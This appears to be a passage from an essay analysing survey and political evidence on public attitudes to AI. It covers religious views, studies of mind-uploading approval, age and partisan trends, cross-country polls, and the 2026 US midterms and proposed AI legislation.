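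Surveys of churchgoers mostly measure concern about AI's effect on Christianity rather than about a singularity. For *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lifeway Research asked 1,200 American Protestants whether they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. Sixty-seven per cent of those with evangelical beliefs were concerned, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Baptists (62 per cent) were more concerned than Methodists (48 per cent). For *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*, the polling firm Barna Group surveyed 1,514 adults in November 2025. A presenter of Barna's research told Christian Daily, in *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*, that the data were "genuinely confounding". Christians said they trusted AI with their spiritual growth, but large majorities worried that it would misinterpret scripture or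 replace God. About 60 per cent of church leaders used AI themselves at least a few times a month.

### Attitudes to copying a mind

The best evidence on transhumanist hopes comes from a group of psychologists in Helsinki who study how people judge mind uploading. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) gave 1,007 people a story based on a version by Yudkowsky. A scientist injects himself with tiny robots that replace his brain cells one at a time and copy them to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the machine. The readers rated the morality of his actions on a scale from 1 to 7.

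Average approval was 4.58 among people who believed that nothing survives death, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among believers in some kind of afterlife. The gap between the first and last groups is two thirds of a point, a little under half a standard deviation. A randomly chosen non-believer would approve more than a randomly chosen believer about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if belief made no difference. Believers averaged close to the middle of the scale, so as a group they were more undecided than hostile. People who felt that their lives mattered in the great scheme of things approved less, but this feeling accounts for under 4 per cent of the variation in approval.

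Other traits predict opinion too. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, ran four studies with 952 participants. People who valued purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned mind uploading more. People who feared death accepted it more, which gives some support to critics who think fear of death draws people to these hopes. Knowing a lot of science fiction strongly predicted approval. The researchers also varied whether the mind went to a chimpanzee, an android or an artificial brain, and whether the body lived or died, and concluded that these details did not explain their results. Laakasuo later told PsyPost that his group had repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust but "cannot make heads or tails" of it.

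Only some of this carries over to other technologies. *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?* found that science-fiction fans were also readier to accept drugs or devices that sharpen the mind, but that valuing purity did not help predict acceptance once other traits were taken into account. In *The shallow of your smile*, a study of software that changes the emotion in a speaker's voice, people who valued purity were, if anything, slightly more accepting. Yudkowsky's guess that science-fiction readers would be the easiest audience holds up well. Disgust and purity seem to matter mostly when a technology touches the body.

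Religious differences over cloning or uploading are probably a poor guide to who will oppose a superintelligence. Of the statements in Bainbridge's survey, "humanity is on the verge of evolving into a higher form of life" came closest to the singularity. Nineteen per cent of firm believers agreed with it, as did 23 per cent of the other respondents, but the gap between the two groups was 43 points on a law against human cloning. A superintelligence in a data centre has no body and creates no children, and people can fear it without deciding whether it has a soul.

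### Are they hostile to technology?

Pew's surveys suggest that dislike of technology does not explain opposition to AI. When Pew began asking in 2021, 31 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 43 per cent of those over 65. By June 2026 the share had risen to 55 per cent among the under-30s, while among people aged 50 to 64 it had fallen from 59 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent. Most of the under-30s use chatbots, and as many of them say that these tools hurt their creativity as say they help it. Many are looking for work, and 73 per cent expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 per cent two years earlier.

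In the study by Dreksler and colleagues, members of the public who used AI more often were more likely to want developers to build systems with subjective experience, and less likely to want governments to ban such systems. That fits Yudkowsky's idea that people accept what no longer startles them. But people who like AI choose to use it, so the link doesn't prove that using it made them like it, and the change among the young suggests that using AI can also make people like it less. Women were more opposed than men to building systems with subjective experience, and people further to the right were less supportive of regulation.

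Party affiliation hardly predicts concern about AI. In June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about it (*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*, 2026). Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in earlier years. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and also concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, although the parties differed on whether scientists could be trusted to keep the public's interests in mind.

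### Other countries

Americans are more concerned about artificial intelligence than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). In spring 2025, 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 34 per cent of people in the median country and only 16 per cent in South Korea.

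The polling firm Ipsos found even wider gaps in 2024, in figures reprinted in Stanford University's AI Index. About 83 per cent of people in China and 80 per cent in Indonesia thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in the Netherlands. Ipsos polls online, and in poorer countries the people it reaches are richer, better educated and more urban than average, so the true gap is probably smaller. Even so, if religion were the main source of opposition, one would expect Indonesians to be more sceptical than the Dutch, because Indonesia is one of the most religious countries in the world and the Netherlands one of the least.

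Studies of mind uploading show a similar pattern. In earlier work that Laakasuo and colleagues cite, more religious people approved less of uploading in an American sample but not in a Finnish one. Political and cultural habits that accompany religion in America may partly explain the difference. The international survey questions, however, concern everyday AI, and people who are happy with an app may feel quite differently about a machine more intelligent than any human.

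### From opinion to votes

In the 2023 AIMS survey, 72.4 per cent of adults agreed that the safety of AI was one of the most important issues in the world. Agreeing with a survey statement requires nothing of people, and the American midterm elections of November 2026 were a better guide to how much they cared about the issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). They talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The same worries turn up in polls about daily life, and all of them concern machines that already exist.

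The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it reported that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly, while those favouring safety did well. That may have influenced candidates. A politician who backs strict rules on AI risks little if most voters like the idea and few strongly oppose it, and can gain the support of the minority who care a great deal.

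President Trump's language changed over the same months. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

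The Future of Life Institute had used almost the same words a year earlier, when it reported 73 per cent support for "robust regulation". Trump has moved towards the public's view on whether there is a danger, but much less on what to do about it. His voters may not push him further. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats, although the two parties were about equally worried.

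By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Any bill the new Congress passes after it convenes in January 2027 will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.
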